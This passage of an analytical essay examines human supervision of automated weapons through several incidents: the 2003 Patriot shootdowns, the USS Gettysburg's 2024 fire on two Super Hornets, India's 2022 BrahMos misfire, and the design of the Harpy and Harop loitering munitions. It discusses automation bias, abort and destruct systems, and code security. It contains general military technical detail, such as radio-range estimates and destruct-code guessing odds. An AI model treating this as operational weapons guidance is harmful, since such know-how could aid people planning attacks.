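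If StrategyPage is right, no one was supervising the battery when it locked onto the aircraft. Otherwise, the operators were watching but did not correct the error in time to stop a friendly pilot from shooting at them. There is too little evidence to tell which happened, so we can learn less about supervision from this incident than from the two shootdowns.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a bombing mission when two Patriot missiles hit his aircraft near Karbala and killed him. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) uses unnamed sources to reconstruct what the soldiers saw. The display at Echo Battery, which fired the Patriots, showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery's own position. Several batteries appeared to be tracking it. Crews had been seeing false missiles for weeks,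 but this one didn't look like those.

Agreement between the batteries made matters worse. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which draws on Central Command's summary, one battery reported the jet as a missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated it a missile. A second battery then detected it and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the others more confident, but both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

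#### Did an order to get ready fire the missiles?

After the Tornado accident, commanders let batteries stay in automatic mode but, as a safeguard, required them to keep their launchers on standby. A launcher on standby cannot fire. Hawley infers that commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

According to Hawley, the safeguard failed because of a misunderstanding about what it did. When the missile appeared, the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready would fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it in the rush.

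The Washington Post reports instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary resolves most of the disagreement. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC report, quotes the summary as stating that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that two missiles then launched. The Post was apparently condensing this. Riggs's sources also described an order to bring up the launchers, which started a sequence leading to an automated launch. Three accounts therefore support the view that readying the launchers let the system fire. Only Hawley reports that the director did not intend it to fire, though he was probably well placed to know because he led the Army laboratory's later study of the accidents. The summary also states that soldiers violated procedures for obtaining launch status,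 but does not explain how.

The standby rule had in effect put a human back in the loop, since nothing could fire until a person readied a launcher. In semi-automatic mode, a separate decision to fire followed, but in automatic mode, readying the launcher was the last human decision before launch. Someone who lost track of the mode could approve an attack while believing that the decision was still to come.

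*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the Tornado case, uses a method of accident analysis that fits this error well. According to this method, accidents most often happen when a controller's mental model of a process no longer matches the process. The director was wrong about what the order would do, although the order was clear and the launchers and software may all have worked as designed.

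#### The last seconds

The operators could have pressed a tab on the display to check the object's speed, which would have shown whether it was flying like a missile or an aircraft. Riggs's sources said the missiles launched before anyone could check. No account gives the number of seconds between the order and the launch.

There was even less time after launch. White radioed that he had seen the missiles, and his father later said in one interview that they hit within ten seconds and in another that they probably hit within four. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley calls this hindsight, which seems right. Even within ten seconds, the director would have had to realise that the battery had fired, see that the target was wrong and get an abort command to the missile. Central Command told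 the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation was apparently not followed.

The official summary and Hawley also differ over the system's error. According to the summary, the batteries misidentified White's aircraft as a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference created a track where there was nothing. In his account, the Patriot missile flew toward this false track, switched on its own seeker near the expected meeting point and detected the F/A-18, which happened to be there. If Hawley is right, no one on the ground had selected White's aircraft, even by mistake, and a friend-or-foe query aimed at the false track would have provided no information about the real aircraft nearby.

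After the impact, the display showed the missile as destroyed, and the crew celebrated. A supervisor who relied on the screen alone would have concluded from this engagement that the system worked.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

A Defense Science Board task force studied Patriot's performance from August 2003 to June 2004 and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or loss of life. But two of the eleven targets it fired at were friendly aircraft.

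The task force identified three shortfalls. The first was the encrypted friend-or-foe system, which had performed very poorly in many exercises before the war, and nobody had fixed it. The second was poor sharing of information between Patriot and other air defences. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", although planners tended to assume that systems routinely exchanged data and matched up their targets. The third was the way the Army operated Patriot. Crews learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, then used it in a war with few missiles and a huge number of friendly aircraft.

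The numbers show why this matters. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose, using an invented rate, that the software displays one sortie in a thousand as an enemy missile and recognises every real missile. There would be 41 false missiles and 9 real ones, so the chance that a given missile symbol is correct would be:

**9 ÷ (9 + 41) = 18%**

Even if the software correctly identified 99.9% of friendly sorties, most of the missiles it displayed would be false. If it mistook only one sortie in ten thousand for a missile, there would be about four false missiles, and the chance that a displayed missile was real would rise to roughly 69%. In an attack by hundreds of missiles with few friendly aircraft around, nearly every missile symbol would be correct at either error rate, and trusting the software would be sensible.

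A crew could not have done this calculation, because nobody had given them the rate of false alarms. The Army had some evidence that the rate was high. CBS News reported that Patriot had misidentified friendly aircraft in tests and exercises since the 1990s, including one in which a battery with simulated missiles would have shot down four F-16s. Riggs reported that a battery in Jordan had seen false missiles before the invasion and that this did not reach the units in Kuwait. He had watched soldiers there prepare for an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly fired at a Navy F-18.

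Crews near Karbala had been told to expect missiles with chemical warheads. If a symbol on the display might represent one, firing may be justified even when the symbol is probably wrong. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to make that possible. It did not suggest removing the automation.

### A job that people do badly

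Hawley wrote a paper warning about automated air defence in 1992, when the Army was deciding to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. After the 2003 accidents, a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley argues that automation changes the operator's job from controlling an engagement to monitoring one, and that people are very bad at monitoring.

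Part of the problem is that vigilance, or staying alert for something that rarely happens, is hard to sustain. The general who asked for Hawley's help described a Patriot operator's day as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured the effect in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines on long patrols. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step each second, and had to respond whenever it made a double jump, which happened only 12 times in each half-hour of a two-hour session. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

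Another part is *situational awareness*, an operator's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Operators who only monitor have to build this understanding when something goes wrong, rather than gaining it as they do the work by hand. Hawley points to considerable evidence that they are slower to detect the problem and to take effective action. During the "minute of panic", a Patriot crew was trying to catch up with an engagement that the computer had been handling.

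The third is automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Some students had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong instructions even though the gauges contradicted them.

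More recent work suggests a little knowledge of AI may make this worse. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, and some of them received advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, not soldiers under attack, so the result applies only loosely to Patriot crews. But it fits Hawley's concern about short training, and the magazine FlightGlobal described the operators who shot down the Tornado as newly trained.

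These three problems do not explain the 2003 accidents equally well. Declining vigilance makes people miss things, but both crews that shot down aircraft saw the symbol on the display, took it seriously and responded quickly. Keeping them more alert would probably not have saved the Tornado. Automation bias and poor situational awareness explain the accidents much better, because the crews accepted the computer's classification and knew too little about the airspace to question it.

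Even "automation bias" may be a little unfair to the crew in the Tornado case. The students in the experiment could see accurate gauges. The Patriot crew had some measurements to consult, but they had received no answer to their query and had a poor link to headquarters. Their superiors had also trained them to trust the system, so their failure to look for contrary evidence was partly a result of Army policy.

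Hawley also criticises the official rules. American air defences had been required to have "positive human control" for about 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met even if that meant little more than having a person at the console. He argues that if the crew is trained poorly enough, an automated system with operators is in practice fully automatic.

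### What changed afterwards

The most drastic remedy came after White's death, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The batteries fired no more missiles during the war, so the rule prevented further accidents of this kind. But a ballistic missile can hit before a unit gets permission to fire, and Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so it is unknown whether waiting for permission would have let one through. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley was writing in 2017.

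The Army also added checks on engagement decisions and changed its training. Instructors now included situations like those of 2003 and taught operators to use the data behind the symbol to question the computer's classification. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system can be wrong. But he also reports that courses had not become much longer, that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and that most of the new training was added to the old curriculum.

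The Defense Science Board wanted to repair the encrypted friend-or-foe identification system and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Royal Air Force recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of failure. The Ministry of Defence wrote in 2004 that it was carrying out the British recommendations. These measures directly address a cause of the Tornado accident but would do little against a phantom like the one Hawley describes.

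It is hard to tell how well these remedies worked. Wrongful shootdowns are rare, and few crews ever face the conditions of 2003, so a period without accidents proves little. It is also possible to blame Patriot for losses it did not cause. When three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, early official statements blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but later reports, described in Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter. That loss should not count as evidence against Patriot's remedies.

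The best evidence is Hawley's account of operational tests of Patriot software upgrades. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in these tests, especially when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not trained for. Hawley gives no rates, so it is unclear whether such incidents had become less common. But the remedies had not removed the problem, and they were weakest in unfamiliar situations, where a human supervisor is supposed to be most useful.

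### Two crews that held their fire

On the night White died, a second Patriot crew, Alpha Battery, faced nearly the same decision about 100 miles south of Echo. Its display changed the symbol for White's wingman from an unknown object to a ballistic missile, and the battery received orders to launch. According to Riggs's sources, the officers waited, examined the flight data and did not fire. The wingman returned safely to the carrier.

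Alpha's officers do not seem to have had better equipment than Echo's, but they were farther back and had more time, which they used to look at how the object was flying instead of relying on the symbol. The crew that shot down the Tornado also had a minute, but had no reason to think they needed to check. Being able to veto a shot is of little use when the operator sees nothing wrong, and these operators got nearly all their information from the machine they were supposed to be checking.

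The next day, Echo's display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command centre and had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed that the symbols were friendly aircraft, in which case the officers' distrust may have saved several lives. But the officers still had no better way than before to tell false missile symbols from real ones, and if one of the fifteen had been real, they would have let it through.

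## Guided missiles in flight: the USS Gettysburg in 2024 and the BrahMos launch of 2022

The Patriot crew that killed Nathan White could in principle have aborted its missiles, but had ten seconds at most to do it. Many missiles fly for longer, some for several minutes. The way a missile finds its target largely determines whether its crew can do anything about a mistake they notice during the flight.

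### What an operator can still do after launch

Some missiles need guidance almost until impact from the ship or battery that fired them. The SM-2, the American naval air-defence missile in the Gettysburg case, flies most of the way on an autopilot while the ship corrects its course by radio. Near the end, a radar on the ship points a beam at the target and the missile steers toward the reflection. If the crew turns the beam off, the missile has nothing to steer toward and will probably miss. Turning off the beam stops working in the last moments of the flight, when the missile will pass close enough to do damage even without guidance. It may also fail if the missile has another way to home in, such as the infrared seeker on one version of the SM-2.

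A two-way data link lets the operator redirect a missile in flight to another target or to empty ground. The missile transmits its position, perhaps with pictures, and receives new instructions. The operator can no longer redirect it once it has too little flight left to turn, or earlier if the link fails. Link failure matters most for loitering munitions.

A command-destruct device is a cruder system, in which a radio receiver is connected to an explosive charge or some other means of ending the flight. It works with any type of guidance, even if the guidance has failed. It is no use once the missile is out of radio range, or once the wreckage would fall on the people the operator wants to protect.

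Fire-and-forget missiles have self-contained guidance, such as motion sensors, satellite navigation or a radar in the nose. The operator can abort one after launch only if the designers have added a communications link or a destruct device. The United States directive on autonomous weapons nonetheless classes many of these missiles as semi-autonomous, because a person chooses the target.

The ability to abort also creates a new way to fail. In June 2017 an American ship test-fired an SM-3, an interceptor for use against ballistic missiles. According to the CSIS Missile Defense Project's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*, a sailor managing the data links mistakenly marked the target as friendly, and the interceptor destroyed itself. In a real attack, the same error would have let a ballistic missile through.

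### How Gettysburg lost track of its own aircraft

The cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defence for the warships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which was in the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. On the night of 21 December 2024, the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi targets, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crews expected. Hours later, Gettysburg fired at two of Truman's own F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned to land on the carrier. The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025, and the fullest public timeline drawn from it is in Marine Corps Times (2025).

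The cruiser and the carrier's aircraft had little practice working together. Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), and a shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. That evening Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft automatically share their positions, failed for about three hours. Commanders also reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, and Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors about it.

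As the jets headed home, the watch in Gettysburg's control room was changing. The crew had reduced the coverage of the cruiser's main radar because a helicopter was landing on the ship. A surveillance aircraft overhead had a radar fault. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the cruiser's friend-or-foe system was also malfunctioning and that the new watch did not know it. The crew thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. When two unidentified objects appeared on their screens, heading toward the ships, the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had fired earlier.

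The hidden fault in the friend-or-foe system was especially harmful because it made a missing reply much weaker evidence that an aircraft was really an enemy missile. In an example with invented numbers, a working system fails to show the reply of one friendly aircraft in a hundred, and an enemy missile never replies. A missing reply is then 100 times as likely with a missile as with a friendly aircraft. If a fault hides half of all friendly replies, it is only twice as likely. The crew would have seen no reply in either case, and without knowing about the fault they would have given its absence far too much weight.

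Kevin Eyer is a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this type. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the investigation came out, he says that the ship automatically sends an encrypted query before any missile shot and will not fire at an aircraft that answers correctly. If so, Gettysburg had an automatic safeguard that a software problem could disable without anyone noticing. Eyer relied on unnamed sources, but the Navy later confirmed that its ships had software faults affecting friend-or-foe identification. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, one officer told reporters that the problem went beyond cruisers, and another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system.

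### Two shots, 92 seconds apart

The USS Gettysburg fired the first missile at about 11:25 p.m. universal time, in the early hours of 22 December in the Red Sea. Its target was a Super Hornet that had been refuelling other jets. The pilot and weapon systems officer watched the launch and assumed that the cruiser was shooting at a drone. Then the missile reached the top of its climb and turned toward them. They ejected, by one account about three seconds before it hit, and a helicopter picked them up.

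The aircrew may have been the first to understand the error, but they had no control over the missile. On the carrier, the strike group's lawyer was the first of its staff to see that something was wrong. Also at 11:25, the lawyer noticed that a supposed cruise missile now appeared as a "blue track", meaning a friendly one. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us."

Gettysburg fired a second missile 92 seconds after the first, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). The target was a Super Hornet that had recently refueled from the first jet, and its crew had just seen that jet explode. They considered ejecting but instead switched on their afterburners to try to outrun the missile, and they survived. The cruiser also came close to firing at a third jet, until someone on board yelled "abort". Because that missile had not been launched, this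 was a veto rather than an abort, and it is the clearest case that night of a person stopping an attack.

There was probably too little time to save the first jet once the missile was in the air. A source told Fox News that the jet was about 10 miles (16 kilometres) from the carrier. Assuming it was about as far from the cruiser and the missile averaged 700 metres a second, the flight would have lasted about 23 seconds. In that time, the lawyer or the aircrew would have had to convince someone on the cruiser that the target was friendly, and the cruiser would have had to cut the missile's guidance.

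The second launch was much easier to prevent. The officers on the carrier had been told that Gettysburg was shooting at friendly aircraft, and they had up to a minute and a half to order it to stop. But investigators found that the battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off an engagement for almost five minutes after the first report. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigation concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

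Eyer explains that the admiral's staff exercised "command by negation", under which the cruiser could fire on its own authority and the staff could overrule it. This is very close to having a human on the loop, except that the staff supervised another crew instead of a machine. It failed the way supervision of machines often does. The attack went ahead by default, and the people who could have stopped it had to become sure of the mistake and speak up during the fight.

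#### Who had doubts

Some people apparently had doubts before the first shot, though the evidence is weaker. Eyer's sources said that one Gettysburg operator had received a correct friend-or-foe reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. When the radar picked the jet up again, the ship labelled it a missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer. On the carrier, a woman said over the air-defence radio that the aircraft was friendly, but she did not repeat it forcefully enough for anyone to act.

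These details fit the official findings quite well. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for not voicing concerns and for relying too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup", a Navy term for speaking up firmly when a superior or colleague seems to be wrong. TWZ adds that some calls to cease fire went out, but the crew ignored or did not hear them.

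The investigators put most of the blame on the captain, Hodges, and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". That may be right given what the crew collectively knew, but much of that information had not reached him, and the Navy found that his team was unable to restore his understanding of what was happening. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Marine Corps Times says the Navy relieved him of his post, while The Washington Times describes the end of a standard two-year tour. The public version of the investigation report does not say whether his departure was a punishment.

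#### Did anyone abort the second missile?

It is not publicly known why the second missile missed. The aircrew told investigators that the missile's rocket motor burned out, that it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them, shaking the aircraft, and that it exploded in the water. WHRO reports that it passed underneath the jet. The Washington Times says that it "deactivated before impact", which could mean that someone aborted it or only that its motor stopped.

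A missile of this kind has a solid-fuel motor that burns briefly, and then the missile coasts, so a pilot would normally see a burnt-out motor late in the flight. The burnt-out motor is therefore weak evidence that the missile malfunctioned or that someone switched it off, though it may have looked that way to a crew that had never watched a missile approach.

The best evidence for an abort is an account from aircrew that circulated soon after the incident. In the version reported in The Aviationist's *Let’s Examine the Pilots’ Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024), an officer who guides aircraft in to land told the captain of the Truman what had happened, and the captain immediately ordered all ships to abort any missiles they had launched. If that order reached Gettysburg while the second missile was in the air, and the crew turned off the radar beam, the missile would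 have lost guidance and could have missed by about the distance the aircrew described.

But it's unclear from the account when the order reached Gettysburg, or whether it did. The Truman's captain commanded the carrier, not the group's air defences, and according to the official finding, the battle watch captain gave no such order for almost five minutes. None of the published accounts identifies anyone on Gettysburg who cut the missile's guidance. It therefore seems somewhat more likely that the missile simply missed, perhaps because the jet was accelerating and the missile was losing speed. The redacted passages may show which happened.

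### The BrahMos that flew into Pakistan

The crew of the Gettysburg probably had a way to abort their missiles but did not know that they needed it. In India's 2022 accident, by contrast, the people responsible almost certainly noticed that something had gone wrong.

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian Air Force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It came down about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan and damaged a wall in a residential area, but there were no reports of injuries, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). Pakistan's military said the next day that its radars had followed the object from the Indian town of Sirsa to where it hit the ground. It said the flight lasted about seven minutes, from 6:43 to 6:50 p.m., and that the object spent more than three of those minutes over Pakistan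 at 40,000 feet, an altitude airliners also use.

India gave no public explanation until 11 March, when it blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. Its defence minister then told Parliament that India had later learned the missile had landed in Pakistan. This suggests that Indian forces had not tracked the missile for its whole flight, although the minister may have preferred not to discuss what they saw.

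Pakistan's foreign ministry asked India whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had not worked. India does not appear to have answered publicly. Kadidal (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, noted that India had not disclosed which version of the BrahMos it had launched. The missile may have had no self-destruct mechanism, or one that failed or that nobody used.

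#### Cause and punishment

In August 2022 the Air Force dismissed three officers, saying they had departed from standard procedures. The Quint asked how this fitted with the earlier talk of a malfunction. A partial answer came in March 2024, when the Air Force told the Delhi High Court that the missile's "combat connectors" had remained attached to a junction box (Negi, 2024, *What Caused Accidental Firing Of BrahMos Missile That Landed In Pakistan*). These connectors are apparently part of the wiring that carries the launch command to the missile. The court of inquiry had heard 16 witnesses and held three members of the combat team responsible, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*.

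Atia Ali Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani research institute, quotes the Indian account that the crew knew the connectors were attached. If so, someone could have prevented the launch by unplugging them. Kazmi accuses India of selectively releasing information about the crew's conduct. One of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court to argue that the Air Force had blamed him unfairly.

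In the case challenging Sharma's dismissal, India's government told the court in 2023 that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. It also said that a court martial had been "inexpedient" because the matter was so sensitive. Pakistan did not accept that the dismissals settled the matter and called for a joint investigation, according to Scroll.in's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore*.

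#### Would a destruct command have worked?

An unplanned missile launch is loud and obvious, so the crew would have known about it within seconds. If they had taken a full minute to report it and get permission to destroy the missile, it would still have been over India, with about six of its seven minutes of flight left. The wreckage would have fallen on Indian territory, which carries its own risk, but the missile would not have entered a nuclear-armed neighbour.

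Radio range should not have been a problem either. Radio waves of the kind used for such commands travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits how far a ground station can reach. A common approximation is:

**range in kilometres = 4.1 × (√antenna height + √missile height)**, with both heights in metres

With the missile at 40,000 feet (about 12,200 metres), an antenna on a 20-metre mast could have reached it from about 470 kilometres away, much farther than it flew. If the missile had flown at 15 metres, as anti-ship missiles often do to hide from radar, the antenna's range would have been only about 34 kilometres, a distance the missile would cover in less than 50 seconds at 700 metres a second. A destruct device would therefore have been far more useful on this flight than on a low-level one.

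### Why test missiles have destruct systems and operational missiles often do not

Engineers expect some test missiles to go wrong. A test range therefore has tracking radars and transmitters along the planned route, and a safety officer who watches where the missile would land if its engine stopped. If that point moves toward a town or a shipping lane, the officer can send a signal to destroy the missile. Nobody is trying to jam the signal, and the range can plan the whole flight so that the missile stays within reach of the transmitters.

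None of this is guaranteed in a war. The missile may fly low, far beyond the horizon, over an enemy who is looking for a way to stop it. The destruct device takes up weight and space, and its receiver gives the enemy something to attack. The device also has to sit beside fuel and a warhead for years without going off. Designers may reasonably decide that a missile with a small chance of accidental launch does not need a destruct device, especially if they can reduce that chance more cheaply with better locks and procedures.

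The argument is different for nuclear missiles because a single accidental launch could kill hundreds of thousands of people and start a nuclear war. In a 1990 article in *Science & Global Security*, the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed that nuclear powers should be able to destroy their own ballistic missiles after an unauthorised launch. Test missiles already carried self-destruct devices, so the basic technology existed.

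An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, but its rocket burns for only the first three to five minutes. The warheads then separate and coast through space, and a destruct charge on the rocket can no longer stop them. To allow a later abort, designers would have to put a receiver and some means of disabling the weapon in each warhead, and keep transmitters in view of the warheads.

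#### Could an enemy seize the command?

The most obvious objection is that an enemy who learned the destruct signal could destroy a whole retaliatory strike from a distance. Guessing the signal is not a realistic threat. If each missile obeys only its own 64-bit code, there are about 18 billion billion possible values. An enemy who sent a million guesses a second for the entire half-hour would try 1.8 billion of them, with about one chance in 10 billion of finding the right one.

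Theft of the destruct codes is a more serious threat. Defenders of the idea can reply that nuclear powers already protect launch codes, and could divide the destruct codes among several people and change them often. But a stolen destruct code might work from any suitable transmitter, while using a stolen launch code requires access to a launcher.

Designers could avoid much of this risk by having a properly authorised launch order turn off the destruct receiver. A stolen code would then be useless in a real war, and the device would still work on a missile that a rogue crew or a faulty circuit had launched. But leaders could not call back an attack they had ordered after a false warning, and such an attack may be a more likely route to accidental nuclear war than an unauthorised launch.

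#### Would it make missiles less reliable?

A destruct device could also go off by accident, though this seems the weakest of the objections. If each missile already has a 10% chance of failing, and the device adds a 0.1% chance of destroying it by mistake, a force of 1,000 missiles would lose about 101 instead of 100. These numbers are invented, but the device would have to be very unreliable to matter much to a large arsenal. A fault common to every receiver would be much worse, because it could affect all the missiles at once. Test flights would help to find such a fault, but not one that an enemy was deliberately saving for wartime.

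It also matters less if a device meant only for accidents sometimes fails, because a 90% chance of destroying a stray nuclear missile is far better than no chance.

#### Would it weaken deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence depends on the enemy believing that an attack would bring devastating retaliation. An enemy that thought it could disable the retaliating missiles, or frighten leaders into cancelling the strike, might be more willing to attack. The counterargument is that no sensible government would bet its survival on having stolen every code, and that turning off the receiver in authorised launches removes even that hope, provided the enemy believes the receiver is off.

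Leaders who think they can cancel a missile launch may order one sooner and on weaker evidence. Their opponent will see missiles coming and may fire back before learning of any cancellation. Limiting the device to unauthorised launches also addresses this problem, but it means leaders can't use the device to correct a mistaken order. Someone designing such a system would have to decide which kind of error is more dangerous.

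As far as is publicly known, the United States never fitted its operational nuclear missiles with such a system. That choice is easier to defend if unauthorised launches are extremely unlikely, which is difficult for outsiders to check. Launch controls can make these launches less likely without interfering with the missile in flight.

Weaker versions of the same objections apply to a conventional missile like the BrahMos. An enemy who stole the codes could spoil an attack, but the country's survival would not usually depend on that attack. An accidental launch between two nuclear-armed neighbours, however, could start a much larger conflict. Building in an abort costs money, adds some risk of failure and gives an enemy a new target. India's accident is about as good a case for accepting these drawbacks as one could find, since the crew would have known immediately that they needed the abort.

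A destruct button would have done much less to protect the first Super Hornet, because Gettysburg's crew thought they were shooting at a cruise missile and would have had no reason to press the button until someone convinced them otherwise.

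## Loitering munitions: Harpy, Harop and drones that lose their data link

A *loitering munition* is a flying weapon that waits over an area for a target and then dives into it. It can stay up for as long as nine hours, while the BrahMos missile that strayed into Pakistan flew for about seven minutes. The longer flight gives supervisors more time to intervene, but they can stop the weapon only if it can receive their order. Some loitering munitions accept no orders after launch, and the others depend on a radio link that the enemy has a strong reason to attack.

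Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned arms manufacturer, sells both Harpy and Harop. Harpy searches for radars and attacks them without an operator's approval. Harop has much the same airframe and launches from the same canisters, but it sends video to an operator, who picks the target and can call off the dive.

### Harpy: no approval and no recall

In its 1982 war in Lebanon, Israel used decoy drones together with anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Harpy grew out of that experience, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. An ordinary anti-radiation missile has to find a radar during a short flight, whereas Harpy can wait in the air for one to switch on.

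The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), written with IAI's help, describes the attack sequence. Before launch, the crew programs the munition with a loitering area and a database of radar signatures. A rocket pushes it out of a canister on a truck, its wings unfold, and a small piston engine takes it to the area at up to 225 knots (116 metres a second). It circles there, comparing any radar signals it picks up with the database, and dives when it finds a match. It can dive vertically, into the blind spot that most air defences have directly above them.

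If the radar stops transmitting before impact, Harpy automatically breaks off the attack and, according to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), goes back to circling. Its launch crew plays no part in this. In effect, the enemy's radar crew has more power over a Harpy in flight than the launch crew does, because it can make the weapon break off by turning off the radar.

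If no radar switches on, what the Harpy does depends on the version. SIPRI reports that most loitering munitions are not recoverable and destroy themselves if they find no target. According to Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, the crew of the newer Harpy NG can instead program it to attack a secondary target or to ditch in a chosen area.

Humans make all their decisions about the Harpy before launch, and IAI advertises this. Its sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent" and lists "Fire and Forget" among its highlights.

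The best argument for this design is that few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, so Harpy is much less likely to mistake a bus for a target than a weapon that relies on a camera. But a radar's signal identifies its type, not its owner. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system, and a weapon like Harpy could tell their radars apart only by location. The signal also doesn't show who is near the antenna. Before launch, the crew has to judge who owns the radar and who is near it, and those judgements have to stay correct for as long as the weapon is in the air.

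IAI worked on a version of the Harpy with a radio link. FlightGlobal reported that it would let ground forces assign targets to a whole squadron of Harpys in flight. The report does not mention an order to stop, and a link that carries new targets does not necessarily carry one.

### Harop: an operator who can call off the dive

Harop also flies by itself to a loitering area. An operator in a control shelter checks its position and status from time to time over a two-way data link with a range of about 200 kilometres. To attack, the operator steers one Harop toward the target area, finds a target in the video and starts the dive. The munition then tracks the target on its own.

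The operator can still abort the attack and send the same Harop back to circle and attack later. When IAI (2017) announced a naval version, it presented this ability to engage or abort in real time as a way to avoid harm to civilians and their property.

Bode and Watts identify four points at which a Harop operator can exercise control:

- choosing where it will loiter
- changing its route on the way there or inside the area
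- inspecting the target before approving an attack
- calling off the attack if the situation changes

Harpy's crew has only the choice of area, plus the choice of what goes in the database.

Sources disagree about whether Harop can also attack without approval. SIPRI lists it as one of the four operational loitering munitions that in 2017 could find, track and attack targets entirely by themselves, but adds that this mode seems to be only for attacks on air defences. The Aviationist writes that Harop lost autonomous targeting when IAI replaced the radar seeker with a camera. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) mentions only a camera seeker and describes the attack as "man-in-the-loop", so The Aviationist is probably right about the version now on sale. The brochure also advertises "autonomous platform operation", which may mean only that the aircraft flies itself.

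Neither the Harpy nor the Harop has landing gear or a parachute. SIPRI describes operators ordering such weapons to destroy themselves. A Harop whose operator finds nothing worth attacking presumably ends its flight this way, but IAI's brochure does not cover this case.

### Hours in the air, seconds in the dive

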